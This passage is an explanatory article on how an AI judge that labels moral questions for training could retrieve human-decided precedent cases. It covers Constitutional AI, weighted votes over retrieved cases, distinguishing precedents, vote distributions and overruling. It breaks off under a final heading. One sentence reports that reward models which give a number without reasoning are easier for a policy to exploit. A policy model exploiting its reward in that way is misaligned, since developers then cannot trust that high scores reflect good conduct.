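# Retrieving similar precedent cases when an AI judge labels moral questions

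## What is an AI feedback label, and why would a judge look up past cases?

An AI feedback label is a verdict, score or preference that one language model gives to another model's response, for developers to use as a training signal. The model that gives the label is the judge, and the model in training is the policy. A short written instruction is enough to get a usable label for many questions, such as whether a summary exceeds its word limit. Moral questions are harder. One proposal, based on how courts use precedent, is for the judge to first look up similar cases that people have already decided.

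Suppose a daughter writes to an AI assistant about her frail mother, whose tests show a terminal illness. The mother has asked what the tests showed, and the daughter wants a message that will hide the diagnosis. In Response A, the assistant writes the message. In Response B, it declines and offers to help the daughter tell her mother the diagnosis. Anyone who wants to train the assistant on this exchange has to decide which response is better, and by how much.

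### From a verdict to a reward

AI feedback grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which assigns a number, called the reward, to any response. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the policy so that responses with high rewards become more likely.

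With AI feedback, developers change the middle step by asking an AI judge, rather than people, which response is better. They can fit a reward model to the judge's preferences, as they would to human ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that they can also skip the reward model and ask the judge for the reward directly.

In the mother's case, the first route would work roughly as follows. The judge's prompt contains the daughter's request, both responses, and a principle, which is a general written rule for the judge to apply, such as "do not help deceive people about serious matters". The judge puts 70% of its probability on B and 30% on A, and those two numbers are the label. The usual kind of reward model (the Bradley–Terry form) treats the probability that B beats A as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two responses. A label of 0.7 for B therefore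 pushes r_B − r_A towards ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A label of 0.5 pushes it towards zero, where the reward favours neither response. The reward model also scores requests that nobody labelled, so many such labels together have effects well beyond this one family.

### Constitutional AI and its successors

Principle-guided feedback originated with a method from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The only human supervision for harm was a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

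Training had two stages. In the first, a model criticised and rewrote its own responses using the principles, and the team fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. The second stage started with labelling. The fine-tuned model produced two responses to a prompt that invited harmful behaviour, and a judge received the conversation, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen. A few worked examples in the same format came before this material. The team recorded the probability that the judge gave to each option, collected 182,831 comparisons this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

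Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models trained on human harm labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained refusal over an evasive one, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Still, the result showed that a judge's labels could replace human ones on questions of harm.

Bai and colleagues found that probabilities made much better labels than verdicts of 0 or 1. When they let the judge reason step by step before answering, its probabilities ran close to 0 or 1, and they got better behaviour by limiting them to between 40 and 60%. If a judge is certain about a contested case like the dying mother, that certainty may just be a result of the step-by-step reasoning.

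Since then developers have divided the principles into more specific criteria. Lambert describes rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model typically writes for each training prompt and a judge then applies. One instruction for generating rubrics for science questions specifies 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 for what a good answer should contain and negative weights for common mistakes. Training on rubrics has improved scientific reasoning and factuality, where a criterion can often state the right answer.

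In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) applied the same technique to general conduct. They had a language model turn Anthropic's current constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored items, such as overstating certainty or facilitating harmful acts. Judges scored candidate responses on the 89 items that were useful in the experiments, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. The starting weights also came from AI feedback. A model ranked the candidates using the constitution as a guide, and the researchers fitted weights to reproduce its rankings. They could then adjust individual weights. Increasing the weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful.

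### Why principles leave moral labels open

The principle about deceiving people clearly applies to Response A if the message states that the tests found nothing. It is less clear whether it applies if the message reads "the doctors want to talk about next steps, and I'll be with you", which is true but still hides the diagnosis. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that every rule in ordinary language has a core of cases where it plainly applies and a fringe where its wording doesn't settle whether it does. His example was a rule against vehicles in the park. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies this point to AI, arguing that a developer who trains a model to be "just" has left the meaning of the word to whatever the model absorbed from its training data. One of the principles from 2022 was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would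 more likely say", but people disagree about whether such a person would write the daughter's message.

A vague principle can still work. Caputo reports that the Constitutional AI team later tried replacing the whole list with a single principle, roughly that the model should do what is good for humanity, and the model trained on it behaved quite well. It detected harmful responses better than an RLHF model did. But longer, more specific lists gave the developers finer control, and the researchers worried that a model's interpretation of so broad a phrase would vary with language, culture and era.

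Clear principles can also conflict. Honesty towards the mother and her claim to information about her own body both favour B. Helping the user favours A, and perhaps sparing a frail woman a shock does too. Drawing one principle at random for each comparison, as in 2022, made the reward model more robust over many thousands of labels, but it doesn't determine how to weigh two principles against each other in a particular case.

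A rubric at least makes the weighing explicit. Suppose Response A scores 1 for fulfilling the request and 1 for helping to deceive someone, while Response B scores 0.3 and 0. If the first item has a weight of w and the second a penalty of d, A's total is w − d and B's is 0.3w, so B scores higher whenever d is more than 0.7w. Somebody still has to choose d. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that even detailed principles leave "considerable latitude" in how to balance competing considerations, and that their framework does not settle which priorities a model should have.

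In mathematics or programming, a developer could find out whether the judge had chosen well, because a program can check the answer. Lambert treats training on such tasks as a separate method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No program can check the answer in the mother's case. To measure how accurately language models could pick the more helpful, honest and harmless response, Bai and colleagues used 438 comparisons that Anthropic's own researchers had written and ranked, so "accuracy" meant agreement with those researchers. For moral labels, it always means agreement with somebody. If human verdicts are the only standard available, there is an obvious case for showing the judge some of them before it decides.

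### Agreement on cases, or principles first?

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed collecting questions that people might put to an AI system, each with human judgements on which kinds of answer are appropriate, to serve as precedents alongside a constitution. They argued that law, medicine and ethics all teach through cases because general rules do not capture how circumstances interact. They also noted that the collection is not trained into any one model, so a community with different values could build its own, and a new model could use an existing collection.

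Caputo draws the philosophical argument from a dispute between two American legal theorists. One of them, Cass Sunstein, holds that people can often agree on how to decide a particular case, and on a modest reason for the decision, while disagreeing about the underlying theory. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, a Catholic doctor, a utilitarian and a daughter who once found out too late might all condemn a false letter to a patient who had asked for the truth, without agreeing on why. Sunstein thinks such agreements make law possible in a society of people with different values. Courts accumulate these decisions, treat them as fixed points, and decide new cases by analogy.

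Sunstein himself raised a serious objection to reasoning by analogy: "Everything is similar in infinite ways to everything else". Analogy alone can't determine which similarities count, and without some account of that, a judge who wants a certain outcome can search for a precedent that supports it. Sunstein replied that reasoning from grand principles is no safer. In *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilization, Justice Holmes did draw an analogy, but he relied on a sweeping idea of the public welfare to reach his conclusion, and he never tested that idea against more modest principles or other relevant cases. Sunstein thought convictions about particular cases should take priority over general theory. By 2001 he had conceded part of the objection and accepted that a reasoner needs principles to choose among possible analogies.

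In Ronald Dworkin's account, a judge faced with a new case drafts several theories that might decide it and discards those that do not fit the important precedents or that state no principle of justice. From the rest, she picks the one that shows the whole legal record in its best moral light. On this view, she needs values because examples alone are not enough to show which principle they illustrate. For example, if one congregation bares its heads to pray and another covers them, a list of approved headwear would look contradictory to someone who did not know that both customs express piety.

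The case of the dying mother shows why the difference between them matters. Imagine that the record contains two decided cases. In the first, a family keeps a grim prognosis from a frail patient who has said he does not want to hear it, and people approve. In the second, a husband hides a test result from his healthy wife, who has asked for it, and people condemn him. One theory that fits both verdicts is that families may withhold bad news from frail patients. Another is that patients decide what they learn about themselves. The mother is frail and has asked to know, so the first theory favours A and the second favours B. Both precedents are sound, but they do not settle the label, and Dworkin is right that something other than the precedents must settle it.

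The first theory no longer fits, though, if we add a third case in which people condemned relatives for lying to a frail patient who had asked. The strength of Sunstein's approach is that a case can rule out a theory without anyone having to win an argument about autonomy. How far a judge can get on cases alone seems to depend on how closely the decided cases surround the new one. When the nearest case differs in some feature, the judge needs a principle to tell whether that feature matters. Neither theorist fully answers this question about moral similarity.

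Dworkin's method also has a gap. He admitted that each judge balances justice against fairness by a personal conception, "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis", and an AI judge that did the same would again be relying on the vague words of the constitution. Caputo therefore recommends that people choose principles and then decide concrete cases under them, so that the cases give the principles content. When people who began from different principles reach the same verdict, the system could build on that incompletely theorized agreement.

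The proposal is based on an analogy with law rather than on measurements. Caputo, who has since begun working with the group behind *Case Repositories*, expects decided cases to make a model's verdicts more predictable. He grants that the model would still interpret those cases using its own prior understanding of words like "fair", and he calls for experiments.

### What looking up a case requires

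Such a judge uses a case bank, which is a stored, searchable collection of adjudicated cases. An adjudicated case is a described situation, with or without a response, on which people have recorded a verdict. Feng and colleagues call their case bank a case repository. A system can search the bank by content using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Texts with similar content should have embeddings that lie close together. Retrieval means fetching the stored cases closest to the new one. A retrieved case counts as a precedent only once the judge determines that it is relevant to the new case.

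The older alternative is fixed examples, which are worked examples that stay the same in the judge's prompt whatever it has to judge. In 2022, the judge had these along with its principle. If the fixed examples dealt with racist jokes and stolen passwords, the judge would still see only those examples when the daughter's request came in. With a case bank that covered hospitals and families, it could look up a case about a patient who had asked.

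## How does a judge that retrieves precedents produce a label?

A judge that retrieves precedents can work in six steps:

1. Store each adjudicated case with its text, its verdict, the reasons people gave, and an embedding of the text.
2. Form a query from the new request, the response under judgment, or both, and embed it with the same embedding model.
3. Fetch the k cases whose embeddings lie closest to the query. The number k is the retrieval window.
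4. Compare each fetched case with the new one. Either accept it as a precedent or distinguish it, which means setting it aside because it differs in a way that matters.
5. Derive a label from the accepted precedents, or abstain if there are none.
6. Record the label together with the cases behind it.

Developers carry out step 1 in advance, and the judge repeats the other steps for every label. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes steps 3 to 5 for moderating Reddit comments and rating the toxicity of social media posts. The other retrieval systems in this section are also built for tasks other than moral judgment, such as filtering content, evaluating AI products or deciding refund claims. It is therefore safer to reuse these systems' designs for moral questions than to assume their results will hold there.

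### Storing cases and forming the query

The judge can take a vote using only the verdicts of the retrieved cases, but the reasons are useful when it has to accept or distinguish a case. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes a content filter that stores a model-written explanation with every example. A model's explanation of a moral verdict may differ from people's reasons for it, so a case bank should show who wrote each explanation.

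The kind of similarity the search can find depends on which text the developer embeds as the query. If the developer embeds only the daughter's request, the search returns cases about illness, mothers and bad news, regardless of what the assistant replied. If the developer embeds only Response A, the search may return other gentle messages, because "the doctors want to talk about next steps" doesn't mention the mother's question. Embedding both comes closest to searching for the conduct itself, which is hiding a diagnosis from someone who asked for it. But a long response can outweigh a short request in the embedding, and the search would then return different cases for Responses A and B, which makes their labels hard to compare.

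The stored texts should have the same form as the query. If they describe only situations but the query also contains a response, the search may match partly on the response's style. Chen and Zhang avoided this problem because they only had to compare comments and posts with earlier ones.

### Fetching the nearest cases

The search ranks stored cases by similarity, often the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Chen and Zhang retrieved 15 cases for each judgment. Databricks' *MemAlign*, which describes a tool that adapts judges to experts' feedback, used five in its tests. Five is also the default in the tool's documentation, MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*. Retrieving more cases makes it less likely that the decisive one falls just below the cutoff, but it also brings in less relevant cases. It can also require many more model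 calls. Chen and Zhang made a separate call for each retrieved case, and at 15 cases per judgment, the 182,831 comparisons behind Constitutional AI would have needed about 2.7 million calls.

The nearest cases may all carry the same verdict. If the fifteen kind lies most similar to the daughter's were all approved, the judge never sees the condemned one ranked sixteenth. Chen and colleagues fetched the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, so their model always had both kinds to compare. But the mix of verdicts is then no longer informative, because every search returns two of each. A developer who fetches cases this way should have the judge read the cases instead of counting their verdicts.

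Developers can also file cases under the rules they illustrate. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026), which applies written safety rules to images, indexes six cases for each rule and retrieves three. The largest gain over using the rules alone was 2.4 points.

### A vote among the nearest cases

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the daughter's request and Response A bring back these three cases:

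| Retrieved case | Similarity | Verdict on hiding the truth | Reason people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family hides a surprise party from the guest of honour | 0.84 | Acceptable | She will soon find out, and will be glad |
| A doctor hides a diagnosis from a patient who asked | 0.80 | Unacceptable | A patient who asks is entitled to an answer |
| A family hides a diagnosis from a patient who had said she did not want to know | 0.74 | Acceptable | She made that choice herself |

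The simplest way to derive a label is a vote in which closer cases count for more:

P(acceptable) = Σ aᵢsᵢyᵢ / Σ aᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the similarity of case i, and yᵢ is 1 if people found the concealment acceptable and 0 if they did not. The remaining term, aᵢ, is 1 if the judge accepts the case as a precedent and 0 if it distinguishes it. A judge that skips step 4 leaves every aᵢ at 1 and gets

(0.84 + 0.74) / (0.84 + 0.80 + 0.74) = 1.58 / 2.38 ≈ 0.66

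so the raw vote favours hiding the diagnosis.

Changing the weights or the window would not reverse this result. An unweighted vote gives 0.67, almost the same. A formula that favours close cases more strongly gives the surprise party, the closest case, even more influence. With a window of one, the party alone determines the label. With a window of two, the vote is 0.51, and the party outweighs the doctor under any formula that gives closer cases more weight.

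### Accepting or distinguishing a case

Chen and Zhang define a precedent as a past case whose circumstances are similar enough to support a similar decision. A past case does not apply if it differs from the new one in some critical respect, so that the argument for the old verdict would fail. This suggests that a judge can test a precedent by checking whether its stored reason still holds in the new case.

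The mother will not be glad when she finds out, so the reason for approving of the surprise party fails. The other family was respecting a patient's choice not to know, and the mother has chosen the opposite. The reason for condemning the doctor does hold, because she asked. Once the judge has distinguished the party and the patient who did not want to know, only the doctor's case remains:

P(acceptable) = 0 / 0.80 = 0

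The label has reversed, although the search results are the same. If the stored reason for condemning the doctor had been that he breached a professional duty, the judge might have had to distinguish his case as well, because a daughter has no such duty.

When the judge distinguishes a precedent, such as the surprise party, that case stops counting but does not become a vote for the opposite verdict. Chen and Zhang note that two cases can differ enough that the argument in one fails in the other, yet still deserve the same outcome.

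The instructions to the judge may be looser than the definition. Chen and Zhang told their model that a past decision was relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment", a test that the surprise party would pass. They also showed it the old verdict while it was deciding on relevance, so it could select precedents to support a particular outcome, as Sunstein worries a judge might. A developer could hide the verdict until the judge has decided whether the case applies, though the stored reason will often reveal it.

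The judge can also compare the cases one at a time or all together. Chen and Zhang used a separate model call for each case, so one case couldn't affect how the model read the next. But the two patient cases are most informative when compared with each other, because people reached opposite verdicts and the obvious difference is what each patient wanted to know. Caputo suggests deciding in advance how a system should draw analogies and distinctions between cases, based on the many examples in law. One such principle might be that a case about withholding information applies only if the person's wish to know was the same in both cases.

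### Binding precedents and examples

Accepted precedents can either determine the label, in which case they are binding, or merely inform it. Chen and Zhang took the most common verdict among the accepted cases, used the closest accepted case to break ties, and did not let the model change the result. Anyone with the list of accepted cases can recompute such a label. But a binding vote ignores anything the old cases did not contain. If the mother were likely to harm herself on hearing the news, the doctor's case would still determine the label unless the judge had distinguished it for that reason.

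Alternatively, the developer can put the precedents in the judge's prompt as examples and let the judge reach its own verdict. Databricks' MemAlign combines the retrieved examples with all the general guidelines it has extracted from experts' feedback. The judge can then weigh a precedent against a principle, but the developer does not know how much influence each case has.

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured that influence for refund and claim decisions. The researchers selected 65 requests on which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wavered between approval and denial. With each request, they showed the model three past cases that were near-copies of it with a few details changed. When they switched the recorded verdicts from "deny" to "approve" and changed nothing else, the model's approval rate rose by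 41.7 percentage points.

The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. With the verdicts removed, the model approved 26.2 points less often after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weak beside the approvable cases. This effect outweighed correct verdicts. The model approved 55.1% of the time with no past cases, but only 44.1% of the time when it saw three approvable cases correctly marked as approved.

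To check whether what the requests lacked justified the lower approval, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of them. The facts lowered approval by 24.6 points on requests the annotators would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny, so the effect was not just a correction towards the right answer. In a separate run, where the cases came from a different request under the same policy, the effect of the verdicts shrank to 9 points, while the facts still lowered approval by 22. The 9-point figure may be the better guide for a moral case bank, which will seldom contain near-copies of a new request.

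These were commercial decisions under written policies, and the effects may be larger or smaller on moral questions. But a similar contrast could arise with the daughter's request. The request looks worse next to the case of the patient who did not want to know, because the mother did ask. That difference is morally relevant, but a judge could be influenced just as much by a morally irrelevant one.

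### Verdicts, scores and preferences

The judge also has to give its label in a form that training can use. A verdict of acceptable or unacceptable is the easiest to derive, because the case bank already stores verdicts. The vote P can also serve as a score, rescaled to 2P − 1 so that it runs from −1 to 1. In the diagnosis example, this score is 0.33 before the judge distinguishes any precedents and −1 afterwards.

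A judge that treats precedents as examples can produce a score with the method that Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used without retrieval in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They asked a model to rate a response from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings, weighting each rating i by the probability P(i) that the model gave it, Σ i·P(i). They then rescaled the average to between −1 and 1. For example, if a judge puts 50% on a rating of 3, 30% on 4 and 20% on 5, the average is 3.7, or −0.4 on a linear rescaling. The average preserves some of the judge's uncertainty, which a single rating would lose.

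A pairwise preference is harder to produce, because each verdict in the example concerns only one course of action. Even if hiding the diagnosis were acceptable, people might find Response B acceptable too, and the vote would not show which was better. When Lee and colleagues asked people to evaluate harmless dialogue, so many responses were equally safe that they had people rate each one separately instead of ranking them. A judge could hold a second vote on Response B, or read the precedents and compare the two responses directly. In a direct comparison, the order of the responses can affect which one a model prefers, so Lee and colleagues asked twice, with the order reversed, and averaged the results.

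With only one precedent left, the weighted vote has another problem. It returns exactly 0 or 1 however distant that precedent is, so one decided case produces complete certainty. A developer can soften this by adding a small amount of evenly split weight to every vote:

P(acceptable) = (Σ aᵢsᵢyᵢ + 0.25) / (Σ aᵢsᵢ + 0.5)

The doctor's case alone then gives 0.25 / 1.30, or about 0.19. More precedents against hiding the diagnosis would bring the figure closer to zero.

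### When nothing is close

If the judge distinguishes every case, the original formula becomes 0/0. Chen and Zhang treated this as a tie among all the retrieved cases, so the closest one determined the label. In the diagnosis example, the closest case would be the surprise party, which the judge had just rejected as irrelevant.

It seems safer for the judge to abstain when it accepts no precedent, or when no case in the bank reaches a minimum similarity. Developers would have to set that minimum separately for each embedding model, since a similarity of 0.74 might indicate a close match in one and a poor match in another. When the judge abstains, they could leave the comparison out of the training data, fall back on principles alone, or ask people for a verdict and add it to the bank. A label of 0.5 would not count as abstaining, because the reward model would still learn from it.

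### Recording the precedents

The record should include the query, the retrieved cases and their similarity scores, the judge's decision on each case, and the version of the case bank. Chen and Zhang argue that such records make decisions easier to audit and let two decision-makers who disagree compare the precedents they chose. If people later overturn the verdict on the doctor, the developer can also use the records to find every label that depended on it.

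When precedents serve only as examples, the record may show only which precedents the judge was given. Chen and colleagues trained their model to answer, then cite the examples it had used, then explain its answer. In use, they stopped the model after the answer to save time, so it never produced the citation.

Some wrong verdicts will get into the bank unnoticed. Yao and colleagues had a second model decide each retrieved case again from its facts alone before the first model saw it. When they reversed a quarter of the stored verdicts at random, decisions shifted by an estimated 18.3 points without this check and by less than 10 with it. The check still missed the target they had set in advance on a stricter measure that also counted the second model's own mistakes. In a moral case bank, such a check would replace human verdicts with a model's, which defeats the purpose of collecting them.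 A developer could instead use disagreements between the second model and the stored verdicts to choose which cases people review.

### Retrieving at every judgment or training a reward model once

A developer can use this judge to label a fixed set of comparisons and then train a reward model on the labels. The precedents affect the labels but are not given to the reward model. Lee and colleagues call this a form of distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another's judgments. From the daughter's request, the reward model might learn to give hiding a diagnosis a low reward. Whether it also learns that the mother's question made the difference depends on whether the labelled comparisons include enough patients who did not want to know.

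The judge can instead run throughout training, retrieving cases for every response the policy produces. Lee and colleagues tested this kind of direct scoring, without retrieval, because a reward model can become stale as the policy's responses grow less like the pre-training-run responses the reward model learned from. On a summarisation task, people preferred the policy trained by direct scoring to one trained through a reward model 60% of the time, with judges of the same size. A judge that also retrieves can search for different precedents as the policy's behaviour changes.

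The two arrangements also differ in how quickly a correction takes effect. Chen and colleagues estimate that a change to their library of examples takes effect within minutes to hours, but retraining a model usually takes days to weeks. A judge that retrieves during training can use a corrected verdict for the next response, while a reward model keeps what it learned from the old verdict until someone relabels the affected comparisons and trains it again.

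Retrieving precedents for every judgment is slow. Databricks reports that searching the stored examples can add 0.8 to 1 second to each judgment. A judge that compares 15 cases in separate calls needs 15 calls per response before it can give a reward, while a trained reward model needs only one.

Researchers have continued to develop direct scoring. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) uses scores that a language model gives during training. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained a judge to reason about several responses before comparing them, and used its comparisons as rewards. They argue that reward models that return a number without reasoning are easier for a policy to exploit. Their judge did not use precedents, but a judge that reasons in words could accept or distinguish them as it reasons.

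Cases can also shape the policy without a judge looking them up. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a model illustrative cases while it wrote training examples about harmful requests. They chose the cases by type of hazard rather than by similarity to each request, and left them out of the prompt when they tested the trained model. It resisted harmful requests better than a model trained on detailed rules, and was more helpful on safe ones. Changing one of those cases afterwards would not change the model unless it was trained further.

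## Where do the adjudicated cases come from, and whose verdicts do they carry?

Before a judge can look up a case, someone has to find it, put it into words and ask people for a verdict. Developers can sometimes take cases from existing records, as Chen and Zhang did with Reddit comments and toxicity ratings. Comparable records of the questions people ask AI systems are scarcer. Feng and colleagues found that online communities had documented only a limited number and variety of these questions, so they proposed a way to build a case bank from scratch.

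### Building a case bank

Their process has four steps, which they illustrated with requests for legal advice. They began with 33 seed cases, many from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice, and edited some for clarity and anonymity. In one case, the owner of a mobile game company that shows ads and sells user data asks for a legal strategy.

In August 2023 the researchers showed the seed cases to 20 legal experts, in online workshops of three or four people. Each case came with five kinds of response: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, specific advice with facts, and a follow-up question. The experts said which kinds they would be comfortable letting a member of the public read, and which facts affected their choice. The researchers call these facts dimensions. For the game company, they included where it operates and whether minors play its games.

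GPT-4 then rewrote the seed cases, changing one dimension at a time. For example, the researchers asked for three versions of the game company's question that varied the advertisers' data collection. The advertisers collected nothing in one, collected data independently in another, and shared data with the company in the third.

The same technique would suit the daughter's request. A model could write three versions that differ only in whether the mother has asked to know the diagnosis, said nothing, or asked not to be told. If people condemn hiding the diagnosis in the first version and accept it in the last, the mother's wish must have made the difference. Two unrelated cases would differ in too many ways to show this.

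In the final step, crowdworkers rate each kind of response from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit the generated cases to remove nonsensical details. Feng and colleagues warn that cases nobody cares about, or that lack key facts, make weak precedents. They were still looking for a way to tell when a case had enough ratings, and they published no results from this step.

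A complete entry pairs the case with these judgements, but for moral questions this leaves out a lot. An entry might record that people want general advice for the daughter, but not whether they think it's acceptable for her to hide the diagnosis. People also aren't asked to explain their ratings, and a judge needs those reasons to decide whether a precedent applies.

Caputo objects to the experts' role. A model can vary only the dimensions the experts name, so their views limit which differences the bank can reveal, and groups with no expert among them have no say in which dimensions are chosen. Doctors might vary the mother's prognosis but not think to vary her religion. If the public started from principles instead, as he recommends, a model could generate the test cases without experts. That would widen the range of views, though the model may generate just as narrow a range of test cases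 as an expert would.

### Later projects

When Caputo first wrote about the project in 2024, nobody had used it to train or align a model. Several of its researchers had meanwhile begun working on written policies. From January to April 2024, they observed 19 workshops in which nine mental health experts, working with OpenAI, sorted example queries and drafted rules for a model's responses. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (2024) gave an early account of these workshops. In *PolicyPad* (2025), Feng, Kuo and colleagues then built a tool that lets experts write a policy together while testing how a model behaves under it in realistic scenarios. In a trial, 22 experts in mental health and law produced more novel policies with it than with a baseline tool. In this work, the cases help experts write rules, and the model follows those rules.

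*PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a system that comes closer to a bank of adjudicated cases. University students used it to write course rules on generative AI. A student who doubted a rule could describe a case, mark whether the rule would allow it, vote on whether it *should* be allowed, and give a reason. Other students then voted, and saw the earlier votes only after casting their own. Nobody could edit a case once it was added, so each vote applies to the text the voter read.

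A case bank is most useful where people's verdicts are hard to guess, and a model can help find such cases. *Botender* (2025) presents a system that generates cases to provoke discussion among community members who are designing a bot together. The system looks for common flaws in the bot's instructions, such as ambiguous phrasing. *Botender* acknowledges that the system may need more community input, such as votes on earlier cases, to find where members actually disagree.

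### What a verdict means when people disagree

Suppose the bank contains a case in which a son hides a terminal diagnosis from his father, who has asked what the tests showed. Of the 100 people who judge it, 60 find the concealment unacceptable and 40 acceptable. Half of the 100 have been seriously ill themselves, and they find it unacceptable by 45 to 5. The other half have cared for a seriously ill relative, and they find it acceptable by 35 to 15.

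If the judge accepts this case as its only precedent, the weighted vote P equals whatever value the bank stores for the case:

| What the bank stores | P(acceptable) | Score (2P − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 0 | −1 |
| Distribution of all votes | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Distribution among former patients | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Distribution among carers | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The majority verdict discards the 40 people who approved and makes separate cases look more decisive together than they are. If the judge accepts three precedents that each split 60 to 40 against concealment, majority verdicts give P = 0, as though nobody had approved in any of them, while stored distributions give P = 0.4.

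This matters most for contested questions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares how models and people make moral decisions about allocating scarce resources, and finds that models can appear to agree with people in clear cases but diverge sharply from them in contested ones. A bank of majority verdicts doesn't show which of its cases are contested.

A distribution of verdicts should be reported with the number of votes. If the public were evenly split, ten people chosen at random would still condemn the son by at least six to four about 38% of the time. A 60/40 split among a thousand people would be much stronger evidence of a majority. Some datasets store only a summary of agreement. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) uses Social-Chemistry-101, a collection of crowdworkers' judgements on everyday situations, in which each record has a moral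 score and an agreement score. The researchers kept 251,334 judgements that each came from a single annotator, so the agreement score on those records can't be a tally of votes.

The reasons for a split also matter. Some voters may have assumed that the father was too confused to understand the answer, and others that he was lucid. Developers could then write a separate case for each assumption and ask again. If voters still split when they all have the same facts, they probably differ in values. *PolicyCraft* let students vote "unsure" and give reasons on both sides, which helps distinguish people who lack information from people who have made up their minds.

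Separate verdicts for each group preserve the most information, but the developer then has to decide whose verdict applies. Chen and Zhang made that choice before retrieval. They treated each Reddit community as its own group, and divided toxicity raters by whether they had seen toxic content and whether they had been targets of it. The daughter's request is harder to assign to one group, because she is a carer, her mother is the patient, and the two groups disagree.

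Caputo notes that letting the majority choose a model's principles imposes those principles on people who voted against them. Following Dworkin, he suggests higher-order principles that limit majority rule where basic rights are at stake. A developer who thought patients have a right to information about their own bodies could apply such a principle here and side with the mother, whatever the carers thought. The developer should then record that the decision came from a principle.

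### Can a judge use separate labels?

When the label is a binding vote, the judge only has to do arithmetic with a stored distribution, but when precedents serve as examples, a language model has to interpret that distribution. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this for hate speech, offensive language and abusive language, using three English datasets with between three and eight annotators per text. All annotators agreed on 69% of the hate speech texts, 42% of the offensive language texts and 86% of the abusive language texts.

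The researchers gave four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, examples labelled with the majority verdict, a list of every annotator's vote, or the proportion of votes for each verdict. The models had to answer in the same form as their examples. The researchers measured how far these answers were from the annotators' votes. When a model gave a single verdict, they used the probability it assigned to each option.

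One measure was Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. With examples in the prompt and an instruction to consider different perspectives, three of the models had these scores on the hate speech data:

| Model | Majority verdict | Proportions | List of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Gemma | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

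Proportions did almost as well as majority verdicts here, and lists of votes did worse. On cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, proportions had at least twice the error of majority verdicts for all three models. The models rarely gave mixed opinions when asked for them. For one tweet about police unions that two of five annotators found offensive, a model predicted five votes of "not offensive". When asked for proportions, it gave all the weight to one verdict.

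Muscato and colleagues conclude that models predict majority verdicts better than they represent disagreement. But they changed the labels on the examples and the required form of the answer at the same time, so we can't tell which change caused the difference. They did not test a judge that sees the full votes, for example that 60 of 100 people condemned the son, but gives a single verdict, from which the developer reads its probabilities. The models were also small, and none of the tasks involved judging whether conduct was morally acceptable. For now it seems sensible to store the full votes, since a developer can always compute a majority from them, and to avoid asking the judge to predict a list of individual votes.

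### Overruling, deleting and limiting a case

Chen and Zhang treat past verdicts as a reliable source of truth, but they also observe that a community's norms shift as its membership changes. Courts face the same difficulty. They usually follow precedent but sometimes overrule it, and a legislature can reverse a decision by passing a law. In 1969 the US Supreme Court replaced its "clear and present danger" test for restricting speech with a narrower one about imminent lawless action. Caputo points out that later judges can learn something from the change itself about which features of a case matter. A bank that erased the old verdict would lose that information.

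The choice between overruling and deleting a case affects the label. In the diagnosis example, the doctor's case was the only accepted precedent, and P was 0. If people reconsider and approve of the doctor, the new verdict changes P to 1. If the developer deletes the case, the judge has no accepted precedent and should abstain, unless the next-closest case applies. The developer could also limit the case to medical professionals, so that it still binds the judge when a doctor asks for help but not when a daughter does.

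Deleting a case is appropriate when it exposes someone's private life or makes no sense. When people have changed their minds, it is better to keep the old verdict beside the new one, but date it and exclude it from the vote. If the facts of a case need changing, the developer should create a new case and collect new votes, as *PolicyCraft* required.

Someone also needs the authority to overrule verdicts. If the developer can reverse any verdict alone, the bank ends up reflecting the developer's values, however many people voted. Caputo argues that the public should deliberate over how models draw analogies from cases, much as legislatures can correct courts. A simple rule would let only a new vote, by at least as many people from the same groups, replace an old verdict.

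### Adding the judge's own decisions

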